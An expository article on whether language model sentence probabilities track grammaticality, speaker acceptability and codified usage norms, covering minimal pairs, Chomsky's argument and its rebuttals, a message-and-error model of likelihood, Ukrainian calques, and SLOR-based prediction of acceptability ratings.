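# Whether language model likelihood tracks norms of correct language use

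## Likelihood, acceptability and correctness

A language model is a computer program that, given some words, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the term by that ability alone. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence. People use these probabilities to test how well a model has learned grammar, to select text for training and to rank translations or essays. They reason that a model learns from a vast amount of human writing, most of it more or less correct, so good sentences should get high probabilities and mistakes should lower them. Whether this reasoning holds depends partly on what "good" means, because the standards of ordinary speakers, rule books and professional editors differ, and a sentence that meets one may fail another.

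### How a model scores a sentence

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a sentence $s$ made up of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens to its left. The probability of the sentence is the product of them all. Since products of small numbers soon become too small to handle, researchers add up logarithms instead:

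$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This sum is what researchers usually report as a sentence's likelihood, or string probability. It is never above zero, and values nearer to zero mean a more probable sentence. Every extra token adds another negative term, so long sentences tend to get low totals whatever their quality. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised score:

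$$\frac{1}{n} \log P(s)$$

Perplexity reverses the sign of that average and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \log P(s)\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 40 equally likely candidates, so text with low perplexity is predictable.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used the sentence "The author laughs." to explain their tests of English grammar. A model might split it into four tokens, counting the full stop, and give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.25 (invented for this example). The product of these probabilities is 0.0000005, and its natural logarithm is −14.51. The average log probability per token is −3.63, which gives a perplexity of 37.6. The table compares this sentence with two others, also using invented numbers.

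| Sentence | Token probabilities | Summed log-probability | Length-normalised score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs. | 0.1, 0.002, 0.01, 0.25 | −14.51 | −3.63 | 37.6 |
| The author laugh. | 0.1, 0.002, 0.0005, 0.25 | −17.50 | −4.38 | 79.5 |
| The author laughs out loud. | 0.1, 0.002, 0.01, 0.05, 0.8, 0.5 | −17.03 | −2.84 | 17.1 |

The agreement error in "The author laugh." makes the sentence 20 times less probable than "The author laughs." The grammatical sentence "The author laughs out loud." has a total log probability nearly as low as the faulty sentence's because it is longer, but it has the highest average per token of the three. Perplexity and the length-normalised score always rank sentences the same way, since one is a transformation of the other, but a total and an average can rank them differently. Another score, SLOR, corrects for word rarity as well as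 length.

Likelihood measures such as perplexity depend partly on factors unrelated to the quality of a sentence. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, warns that how a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity, which complicates comparisons between models. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. On the same text, GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 when the software splits the text into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap and most predictions have more context.

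Tokenisation also handles some kinds of language worse than others. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) compare the English word "tokenization" with its Irish equivalent, "ionchomharthú". One common tokeniser splits the English word into "token" and "ization", but splits the Irish word into five fragments that mostly cut across its meaningful parts. Dialect words and unusual spellings can be split in the same way. A dialect word may contribute five or six terms to the sum where its standard counterpart contributes one, so part of any gap between their scores may come from the splitting.

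### Probable, acceptable, grammatical, correct

Likelihood, grammaticality, acceptability and correctness are different properties of a sentence, and none guarantees the others. A sentence has a probability only relative to a particular model and the text it was trained on. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, define grammaticality as conformity with the syntactic rules of a language, and acceptability as how a speaker perceives the sentence. Correctness, in the sense that matters to a schoolteacher or a publisher, also depends on an authority, since a sentence is correct when it satisfies a codified rule or the standards of a profession.

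Noam Chomsky devised the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the 1950s to argue that statistics cannot define grammar. It breaks no rule of English syntax, but Leivada and Westergaard class it as unacceptable because readers struggle to give the whole a coherent meaning. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) say that it had a low probability when Chomsky coined it. The qualification about time matters because linguists have since quoted the sentence so often that a model trained on web text may well assign its last word a high probability.

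The opposite case is "More people have been to Russia than I have". It reads smoothly and people rate it highly in experiments, yet it is ill-formed because the opening sets up a comparison between two groups of people and "I" does not supply the second group. Many readers never notice this, and those whom Leivada and Westergaard questioned offered interpretations such as "more people than just me have been to Russia", which the sentence does not express.

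A sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Hu and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since people seldom write about more than one moon. Similarly, "Cordelia went to the store" should be less probable than "He went to the store", although both are grammatical.

Ukrainian offers a clear example of a usage that is common but proscribed. Journalists regularly write «підняти питання» (*pidniaty pytannia*, "to raise a question"), but usage handbooks treat the phrase as a calque, a word-for-word borrowing from Russian, and prescribe «порушити питання» (*porushyty pytannia*) instead. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) describes output of this kind as fluent and wrong, in a way that a measure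 of fluency will not detect. The proscribed phrase sounds natural to many speakers and violates no principle of syntax, so it is wrong only by the codified norm.

A sentence can also be grammatical but so hard to follow that almost any editor would recast it. In "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. The sentence is difficult because it strains the reader's memory, and that strain can also hide real errors. Leivada and Westergaard cite "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a required verb. People tend to accept it because they lose track of how many verbs the sentence needs.

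### Who decides what is correct

Languages differ in who sets their rules. France and Spain have academies that publish dictionaries and rule on usage. Ukraine has a National Commission for State Language Standards and an official orthography, last revised in 2019, which regulates the forms of words as well as their spelling. The orthography does not settle which calques count as errors, so Babarytskyi and colleagues relied on usage handbooks by individual writers and dropped the items on which their sources disagreed. English has no academy. Its rules come from dictionaries, handbooks and publishers' style guides, which can contradict one another. For example, the *Chicago Manual of Style* recommends a comma before the "and" that introduces the last item in a list, while the Associated Press leaves it out of simple lists.

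Professional norms are even looser. Translators, editors and reviewers learn them through training, style guides and corrections from senior colleagues. Much of what they learn concerns clarity, tone or fitness for a purpose, which they can't judge for each sentence by consulting a rule book.

Linguists distinguish descriptive accounts of a language, which record how people use it, from prescriptive accounts, which set out how they should. A descriptive linguist who finds «підняти питання» in the newspapers will report that it is part of present-day Ukrainian. A handbook's advice against the phrase can be consistent with that report, because the advice is a recommendation, often made for the sake of consistency, tradition or a language's independence from its neighbour. Defenders of prescription point out that a shared written standard lets people from distant regions understand one another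 and gives schools and courts a fixed reference. Critics focus on the people it disadvantages. Platzgummer and colleagues stress that standard languages developed alongside nation-building and colonialism, and that a standard marks some people's speech as fit for public life and other people's as fit only for the home. They also report that sociolinguists distinguish standard languages from other varieties by the fact that institutions enforce them.

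Likelihood partly fits each of these accounts. A model learns to predict its training text without being given explicit rules, so the score is descriptive in origin. But schooling, editing and spell-checking have shaped much of that text, so it already partly reflects the prescribed norm. Platzgummer and colleagues relay an argument that language models became possible only because mass literacy in standard languages had produced so much uniform writing. They add that more people regard the standard as the best form of their language than use it, so models may reinforce frequent forms rather than prescribed ones.

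### Minimal pairs

Subject matter, length and rare words all affect a sentence's probability, so a low probability alone is weak evidence of whether the sentence is correct. Marvin and Linzen note that no threshold can separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones, because a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some must fall below any threshold.

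Experimenters therefore compare sentences two at a time. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one element, and only one of the sentences meets the standard, as in "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh" (linguists put an asterisk before an ungrammatical sentence). The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the good sentence. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 such pairs from templates. In some of them a distracting noun stands between subject and verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "\*The farmer near the parents smile". Experimenters could test pairs like these by comparing only the probabilities of the two verbs. But in "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here", the error comes from combining "most" with "ever", so they have to compare the probabilities of the complete sentences.

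Hu and colleagues require that the bad sentence in a minimal pair be a likely slip in expressing the same message as the good one, with exactly one error between them. They illustrate this with the eight strings formed from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical, so there are 15 ways to pair a good string with a bad one, but only seven of these pairs are minimal. Looser pairs can lead to false conclusions. A model might well give "\*He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia", and the result would be weak evidence of how well the model handles pronouns.

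The same design works for codified norms. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative, a special form of a name, when a speaker addresses someone, so Babarytskyi and colleagues pair «Олеже, зайди» ("Oleh, come in") with «Олег, зайди», which uses the plain form. Such pairs are never perfectly matched. The vocatives in their test are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the plain forms. Summing log-probabilities therefore puts the correct sentence at a slight disadvantage, so they also report a length-normalised comparison.

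### Which models researchers can score

All of this requires a model that exposes its probabilities, and the model's training matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers then train it further on instructions paired with appropriate responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that answers questions in a chat. A base model's probabilities estimate what people write. After tuning, they also reflect what a suitable answer looks like, and they may become a poorer guide to ordinary usage. Hu and colleagues used only base models. Babarytskyi and colleagues scored six models before and after instruction tuning, and after tuning, five of them gave the higher probability to the correct Ukrainian sentence in a pair less often. The largest drop, in a small Llama model, was from 68.4% of pairs to 57.8%.

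Most experiments use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the model and read the probability of every token. Closed services seldom allow this. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities for the tokens a model outputs, but a researcher who wants to score "The author laughs" needs them for words she has supplied. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written to OpenAI's format, lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored and the corresponding field in the reply as always empty. Availability also varies by model. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, programmers report obtaining log-probabilities for the output of several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, but error messages in other configurations.

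This restriction limits the evidence, and Babarytskyi and colleagues concede that their results describe "what can be measured, not necessarily what is deployed". Hardware also limited them to models with at most 12 billion parameters, and they ran most of those above 3 billion in a compressed form without measuring how compression affected the scores. In one numerical format, three models returned no valid number for any sentence, and a script that didn't check for invalid numbers would have recorded 1,444 wrong answers for each model.

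### Three human standards

Experiments compare likelihood with three kinds of human judgment. Some use acceptability judgments from ordinary speakers, who either choose between two sentences or rate each one on a scale. Hu and colleagues reuse ratings from 1 to 7, rescaling them within each participant to correct for some people rating more generously than others. Other experiments use codified rules as an answer key. Babarytskyi and colleagues say that their key measures "agreement with a codified standard, not acceptability to speakers". Two native speakers, both co-authors, marked the normative sentence in each of 368 pairs without consulting dictionaries, and matched the key on 97.0% and 98.9% of them. However, they were asked about the norm, and might have answered differently if asked which sentence sounded natural. The third kind of judgment comes from professionals, who rate translations,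 make corrections or indicate which texts they prefer.

Grammaticality is missing from this list because nobody can observe it directly. Leivada and Westergaard point out that linguists learn what a language's grammar permits mainly by asking speakers what they accept, and that studies labelled "grammaticality judgment" and "acceptability judgment" use the same technique. When researchers report that a model's scores agree with grammaticality, they have compared the scores with labels that come from linguists' analyses, speakers' ratings, or both.

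## What theory predicts about probability and correctness

Linguists argued over whether probability can stand in for grammaticality long before anyone had a good language model to test. Chomsky argued in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that it cannot.

### Chomsky's argument and the replies

The book considers several ways to pick out the grammatical sentences of English. A record of what people have said is not enough, because speakers constantly produce new sentences. Meaning is not enough either, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are equally nonsensical but only the first is grammatical.

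Chomsky then assumed that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds. Yet speakers read the original with normal sentence intonation and the reversal as a list of unrelated words, and they remember the original more easily. Similarly, perhaps nobody has ever said "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but every speaker knows that only "whale" is grammatical there.

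He also claimed, more broadly, that if someone ranked all word sequences of a given length by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list". This claim has held up much better than the one about the two strings.

Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), traced the mistake about the two strings to an unstated assumption that a model must assign zero probability to anything absent from its training text. That is true only if the model's probabilities are the raw frequencies of word sequences. Such a model fits its sample too closely and predicts new text badly. Statisticians already had a remedy, a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which Good published in 1953, that reserves some probability for unseen events.

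Pereira tested the example on a very simple model, which predicts each word $y$ from the preceding word $x$ by way of 16 hidden classes $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The model learns its classes from newspaper text. If "colorless" tends to occur in the same contexts as other adjectives, "green" can get a reasonable probability after it even though the two words never appear together. Using classes also means the model has to learn only about 320,000 numbers, instead of one for each of the 100 million word pairs that a 10,000-word vocabulary allows. The model gave the original sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal.

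Other models give the same ranking with very different margins. Jon Sprouse and colleagues calculated probabilities from three-word sequences, found the reversal about 38 times less probable, and conceded that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) used a new sentence of the same type, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily". GPT-2 assigns it a probability of about $2^{-90}$, against $2^{-93}$ for its reversal, so the reversal is only about eight times less probable. GPT-2 is far more capable than Pereira's model but produced a far smaller gap, though on a different sentence, so the size of the gap is evidently a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

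Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, accepts that such counterexamples refute what Chomsky wrote, but thinks he was attacking something else: a theory of learning that doesn't explain how people generalise from sentences they have heard to sentences they have not. Every language model generalises in some way, so Hao sees no real disagreement. A footnote in *Syntactic Structures* partly supports this reading. In it, Chomsky allows that there may be a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax, and says only that every proposal he knows of has obvious flaws. But the main text refers to "any statistical model" without that qualification.

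The zero-probability assumption was only one of Chomsky's objections. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, lists two others, which smoothing does not resolve. The first is that probabilities mix in knowledge of the world, since "New York" is more frequent in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to language. The second is that probabilities describe the language people produce, whereas Chomsky wanted to describe the knowledge in a speaker's mind.

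More recently, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) argued that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to these models. People can recognise that a sentence is odd but correct, or common but wrong. A model that outputs only probabilities has no separate measure of correctness, and better probabilities would not provide one. In later work with Danny Fox, Katzir granted that probability may still sometimes match grammaticality closely enough to be informative.

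### The key to the cabinets

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use models' internal states to dispute Katzir's claim, but they agree that the likelihood a model assigns to a sentence can diverge from the sentence's grammaticality. Their example is "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be "is", to agree with "key", but writers often make this mistake when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes just before the verb. They compare this with a grammatical sentence of 18 words about a key too rusted to fit into its keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is surely more likely to appear in ordinary text.

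Wang and colleagues report, from an essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox, that GPT-2's probabilities for these sentences differ by a factor of 146 trillion. They print the rusted-key sentence as the more probable one, but this is almost certainly a slip. They cite the figure to show that models do not always score ungrammatical sentences lower, and it shows that only if the ungrammatical sentence is more probable. The sentence lengths also suggest a slip. The rusted-key sentence has nine more words, and if each made it 37 or 38 times less probable, which is plausible for GPT-2, the total factor would be about 146 trillion.

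On that reading, a sentence with a plain agreement error is far more probable than a correct one, mainly because it is shorter and describes a more ordinary situation. To learn anything about grammar from the two probabilities, a researcher has to separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of its grammar.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues build their theory on that separation. They suppose that a writer starts with a message $m$ and then either words it grammatically ($G = 1$) or makes an error ($G = 0$). The same string may come about in several ways, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

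$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The last factor, $P(m)$, is how often people want to express the message. The middle factor is how often they word it correctly or incorrectly, and the first is how likely the attempt is to produce this string.

Hu and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. Ordinary meanings have several, as in "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". They therefore count the choice of wording as part of the message, so these two sentences express different messages in their model.

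Errors are rare in this account. A writer makes one with a small probability $\epsilon$, makes a further one with the same probability, and each time has $K$ possible errors to choose from. If the writer does go wrong, the chance of producing a particular string $d$ errors away from the correct wording is

$$P(s \mid m, G = 0) \approx \frac{1-\epsilon}{K} \left(\frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)^{d-1}$$

Multiplying this by $\epsilon$, the probability of making an error, gives roughly $(\epsilon/K)^d$, so each extra error multiplies the probability by another small factor.

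A grammatical string $s$ can arise as the correct wording of its own message $m^*$ or as a botched attempt at some other message. The second route contributes very little as long as $s$ does not closely resemble the wording of much more common messages. An ungrammatical string $s'$ can arise only through error, most often from the message whose correct wording is nearest. For a minimal pair, in which $s'$ is one error away from $s$, this leaves

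$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m^*), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

The theoretical case for minimal pairs is that both sentences have the same message term, so subtracting one sentence's log probability from the other's leaves only the effect of the error.

The theory also explains why GPT-2 finds "The moons emerge" less probable than "\*The moon emerge". The faulty string is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". If $P_1$ is the probability of the message about a single moon and $P_2$ that of the message about several, then

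$$P(\text{The moon emerge}) \approx \frac{\epsilon}{K}(P_1 + P_2), \qquad P(\text{The moons emerge}) \approx P_2$$

If $\epsilon/K$ is one in a hundred, the ungrammatical string becomes the more probable one when people write about a single moon more than 99 times as often as about several. This is plausible because Earth has only one moon. Grammar still has an effect, as GPT-2's average log-probability is higher for the three grammatical strings in the set of eight than for the five ungrammatical ones.

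The error model fits slips better than scrambled text. Reversing a five-word sentence takes several errors, and each should multiply the reduction in probability, yet GPT-2's probability for Futrell's reversed sentence is only eight times lower than for the original. This is possibly because web pages contain many keyword lists and other fragments that were never meant as sentences, so after two or three unrelated words, another is not especially unlikely. The problem matters less for minimal pairs, which contain a single error.

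### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions, and their tests on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs largely support them.

**Paired sentences should have correlated probabilities.** In the theory, the probability of each sentence in a pair depends on the probability of their shared message, so both should score high if the message is commonplace and low if it is bizarre. If likelihood depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical string would instead have a probability near zero. The correlation should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. The derivation requires that the error rate not vary too much between messages. Hu and colleagues mention a likely exception, messages whose correct wording has several levels of nested clauses, where writers may make more errors.

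**Differences in probability should track differences in acceptability.** Hu and colleagues assume that a speaker's rating reflects how plausible the message is and how badly the sentence is formed. With $E = d \log(\epsilon/K)$ for the cost of the errors, a negative number, and with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, the ratings are

$$\text{Acc}(s) \approx W_1 \log P(m^*), \qquad \text{Acc}(s') \approx W_1 \log P(m^*) + W_2 E$$

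Plausibility cancels within a pair, leaving a difference of $-W_2 E$ in rating and $-E$ in log-probability, so the two differences should rise and fall together. (The published derivation omits the minus sign from the rating difference, which does not affect the prediction.) Since every true minimal pair contains exactly one error, $E$ varies between pairs only if some errors are rarer than others. The theory therefore predicts that people object more to rarer errors. That is plausible for slips, but it also implies that an error many people make should sound almost normal.

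**Probability may separate unpaired sentences poorly.** Suppose a researcher puts all the sentences into one pool and draws a grammatical sentence $g$ and an ungrammatical sentence $u$ at random. The chance that $g$ has the higher probability is the AUC, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If each ungrammatical sentence contains one error, $g$ scores higher when

$$\log P(m_g) - \log P(m_u) > \log \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

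The right-hand side is negative, which favors grammatical sentences. If the pool consists of minimal pairs, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences express the same range of messages, so the left-hand side is positive as often as negative and the AUC must be above 0.5. It may be only slightly above, because the margin depends on how much messages vary in probability.

As an invented example, let $\epsilon/K$ be one in a thousand, which has a natural logarithm of −6.9, and let the log-probabilities of messages follow a normal distribution. The AUC is about 0.84 if the standard deviation is 5, and about 0.69 if it is 10. In both cases the grammatical sentence would still be more probable than its own partner in every pair. If the pool does not consist of minimal pairs, the ungrammatical sentences may express more common messages, and the AUC can drop below 0.5.

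The theory therefore predicts what Chomsky claimed in arguing against probabilistic models, that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be scattered throughout a list ranked by probability. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, some threshold should divide good sentences from bad. Marvin and Linzen had already given one reason why no such threshold can exist. The theory adds another, since messages vary in probability even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. Leivada and her colleagues also point out that people can judge a sentence without another to compare it with, and the theory doesn't remove that difference between people and models.

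Language models nearly always write grammatical sentences, even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly. Hu and colleagues treat this as an open puzzle, but their own assumptions partly explain it. Under those assumptions, all ungrammatical strings together have a probability of at most about $\epsilon$, so a model that draws sentences at random will seldom produce one. Many individual ungrammatical strings can still be more probable than many individual grammatical ones.

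The theory also suggests that removing variation unrelated to grammar would improve the separation. One option is to subtract the log-probability of the words taken separately, so that rare words count less heavily against a sentence. If $\sigma_X$ is the spread of the model's log-probabilities, $\sigma_Y$ the spread of the word-frequency term and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the subtraction reduces the spread whenever $\sigma_Y < 2\rho\sigma_X$. Hu and colleagues expect that condition to hold in most collections of sentences, though someone could defeat the correction by choosing grammatical sentences with common words and ungrammatical ones with rare words. SLOR also divides the result by sentence length. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average amount by which a word's context raises its log-probability above its base rate, but they have no comparable proof that it improves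 separation.

### When the proscribed form is common

All three predictions assume that errors are rare. This is reasonable for errors like "The moon emerge", which hardly anyone would defend on reflection. It is less reasonable for violations of codified norms, because people who write usage handbooks have little reason to warn against something nobody writes. Many of the forms they warn against are widely used, and some are more common than the forms they recommend.

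The following calculation extends the framework to such cases. It is an illustration with invented figures and does not come from Hu and colleagues. Suppose that a message has two wordings, one that follows the norm and one that the norm proscribes, and that a share $q$ of writers use the proscribed one. An ideal predictor, whose probabilities match actual usage exactly, assigns $(1-q)P(m)$ to the normative sentence and $qP(m)$ to the other. The message cancels, as in any good minimal pair, and the log-odds in favour of the norm are

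$$\ln \frac{P(s_{\text{norm}})}{P(s_{\text{proscribed}})} = \ln \frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Share of writers using the proscribed form ($q$) | Log-odds for the norm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | +4.60 |
| 0.10 | +2.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.66 | −0.66 |
| 0.80 | −1.39 |

Once more than half of writers use the proscribed form, the ideal predictor gives it the higher probability. More training data from the same sources would not help, because the model would only estimate $q$ more accurately. A weak model might pick the normative form by accident and so score higher on the test than a better model. The guarantee about pooled minimal pairs also reverses, because the threshold in the AUC condition becomes $\ln(q/(1-q))$. This is positive when $q$ exceeds one half, so the AUC falls below 0.5.

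Even when $q$ is small, the positive log-odds show only that the normative form is more common. A permissible variant that one writer in ten uses would have the same score as a proscribed variant with the same frequency, so the score can't identify which one is proscribed. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" will also differ in probability, though neither is wrong.

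Dividing a sentence's log-probability by its length can hide a mismatch between usage and the norm. Suppose that four writers in five use the proscribed form, that its sentence has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −30, and that the normative sentence has 11 tokens. An ideal predictor then gives the normative sentence a log-probability of −31.39. Its average per token is −2.85, compared with −3.00 for the proscribed sentence, so the normative sentence scores higher after length normalisation even though most writers use the other form. For an ideal predictor, the total is the right measure of usage, and the average agrees with the norm here only because the normative sentence has an extra token. Real models are not ideal, and a researcher may have good reason to correct for length, but a result that changes with the correction is weak evidence about whether likelihood tracks the norm.

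### Conditioning on register

The share $q$ also varies with register, the kind of language people use in a particular setting. Suppose that general text makes up 80% of a corpus and edited text the other 20%, that the message is equally common in both, and that the proscribed form has a share of 0.8 in general text and 0.1 in edited text. Over the whole corpus,

$$q = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

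The log-odds for the norm are therefore about −0.66. If the preceding text shows that the passage is edited, the relevant share is 0.1 and the log-odds rise to about +2.2, so the same predictor that failed the test in the first setting now passes it.

Context can favour the norm without being conclusive. If the probability of edited text given the context is $r$, the share becomes $0.1r + 0.8(1-r)$, which drops below one half when $r$ exceeds about 43%. Without any context, $r$ is 20%. With these figures, an opening that is just over three times as common in edited text as in general text is enough to make the form that follows the norm more probable.

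When a model scores a sentence on its own, the score reflects a mix of registers, in proportions set by whoever assembled the training data. The words before the disputed form change that mix because they indicate the register, so a test written in formal sentences may produce more normative results than one written in casual sentences. Researchers who want to study edited usage could place the same passage of edited prose before both sentences in each pair and report how much the scores change.

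An edited context leads a model to predict what edited writers do, which matches the codified norm only as far as editors enforce it. If most edited Ukrainian text contains the calque «підняти питання», an edited context will favour the calque too. Babarytskyi and colleagues' results for Ukrainian fit this account. For the model to favour the codified form in such a case, the context would have to point to a much narrower body of writing, such as work by writers who follow the handbooks.

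## Predicting speakers' acceptability ratings

If a sentence's probability depends on both how common its message is and how well formed it is, raw likelihood should predict people's ratings only weakly. A score that removes some of the variation unrelated to well-formedness should predict them better. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) tested this in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* with models far simpler than today's, and later rating studies have largely built on their methods.

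### Round-trip translation

The experiment needed sentences of every degree of naturalness. Published text contains few bad sentences, and errors that researchers insert by hand reflect their own ideas of what an error is. Lau and colleagues therefore took sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. One original sentence, which ended "their firepower was deadly", had a mean rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4. The version translated back from Spanish ended "their firepower was mortal" (3.00), the one from Norwegian ended "their firepower fatal" (2.40), and the one from Japanese ended "firepower they were fatal" (1.18).

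Online workers judged 2,500 such sentences for naturalness. The instructions avoided words like "grammatical" because the researchers wanted intuitions, not rules remembered from school. Some workers chose between "natural" and "unnatural", some used four categories, and others moved a slider. The format made little difference: average ratings from any two formats had a correlation of at least 0.92. (The correlation, $r$, is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for.) The ratings correlated only weakly with sentence length, at about −0.1.

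Workers who rated sentences with a slider often chose the middle. To find out whether they did so merely because the slider allowed it, Lau and colleagues asked people to rate numbers from "definitely odd" to "definitely even", and drawings of people from thin to fat. Hardly anyone used the middle for numbers, while sentence ratings were spread out much like those of body weight. Acceptability therefore seems to be a matter of degree even for a single speaker. The researchers concede that the underlying grammar could still be all-or-nothing, with memory limits or odd meanings producing the intermediate ratings.

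### From probability to SLOR

The models learned from about 100 million words of ordinary text, without any ratings. The simplest were n-gram models, which predict each word from the one, two or three words before it. The most powerful was a recurrent neural network, which uses a compressed summary of all the preceding words.

"I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable, because "yak" is a rare word. SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012 for a different task, corrects for this and for length. Let $p_u(w)$ be a word's base rate, its share of all the words in a large corpus. The log-probability of each word in a sentence then splits into two parts:

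$$\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) = \log p_u(w_i) + \log \frac{p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}{p_u(w_i)}$$

The first part depends only on how common the word is. The second is the amount by which the preceding words make it more or less expected. Over a whole sentence, the first parts add up to $\log P_u(s)$, the log-probability of the words taken separately. Subtracting this leaves $n$ contributions from context. Their total usually grows with the length of the sentence, so the last step is to divide by $n$:

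$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)}{n}$$

Suppose context raises the probabilities of the four words in "I saw a yak" to 2, 50, 10 and 10 times their base rates. The product of these factors is 10,000, so SLOR is $\ln(10{,}000)/4 = 2.30$. In "\*I saw cat", the factors are 2, 50 and 4, so SLOR is $\ln(400)/3 = 2.00$. The table adds invented base rates of 0.01 for "I", 0.0002 for "saw", 0.02 for "a", 0.00005 for "cat" and 0.0000002 for "yak".

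| Sentence | Log-probability | Length-normalised score | Log-probability of separate words | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a yak | −23.25 | −5.81 | −32.46 | 2.30 |
| \*I saw cat | −17.03 | −5.68 | −23.03 | 2.00 |

The faulty sentence has the higher log-probability, and dividing by length does not change the order. Only SLOR ranks the correct sentence first, because it doesn't penalise the sentence for containing a rare word.

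In the experiment, SLOR improved the recurrent network's predictions for all the translated sentences, including sets that Lau and colleagues made from Wikipedia articles in four languages. The last column of the table gives two estimates of how strongly one person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's.

| Test sentences | Log-probability | Length-normalised score | SLOR | One person |
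|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66, 0.71 |
| English textbook examples | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.73, 0.78 |

Subtracting the word-frequency term without dividing by length lowered the network's correlation on English Wikipedia from 0.44 to 0.33, probably because it favors long sentences. Some scores based only on a sentence's least expected words did slightly better than SLOR, reaching 0.62 on the same sentences, which suggests that a few unexpected words largely determine how acceptable a sentence sounds.

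The exception is the last row of the table, which covers 133 examples from David Adger's syntax textbook *Core Syntax*, chosen so that none had an odd meaning. SLOR did worse than raw log-probability on these examples. A model that used only the previous word as context, with each sentence scored by its worst word, reached a correlation of 0.51, twice what the network reached with SLOR. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the examples being under ten words long and often going wrong at one identifiable word.

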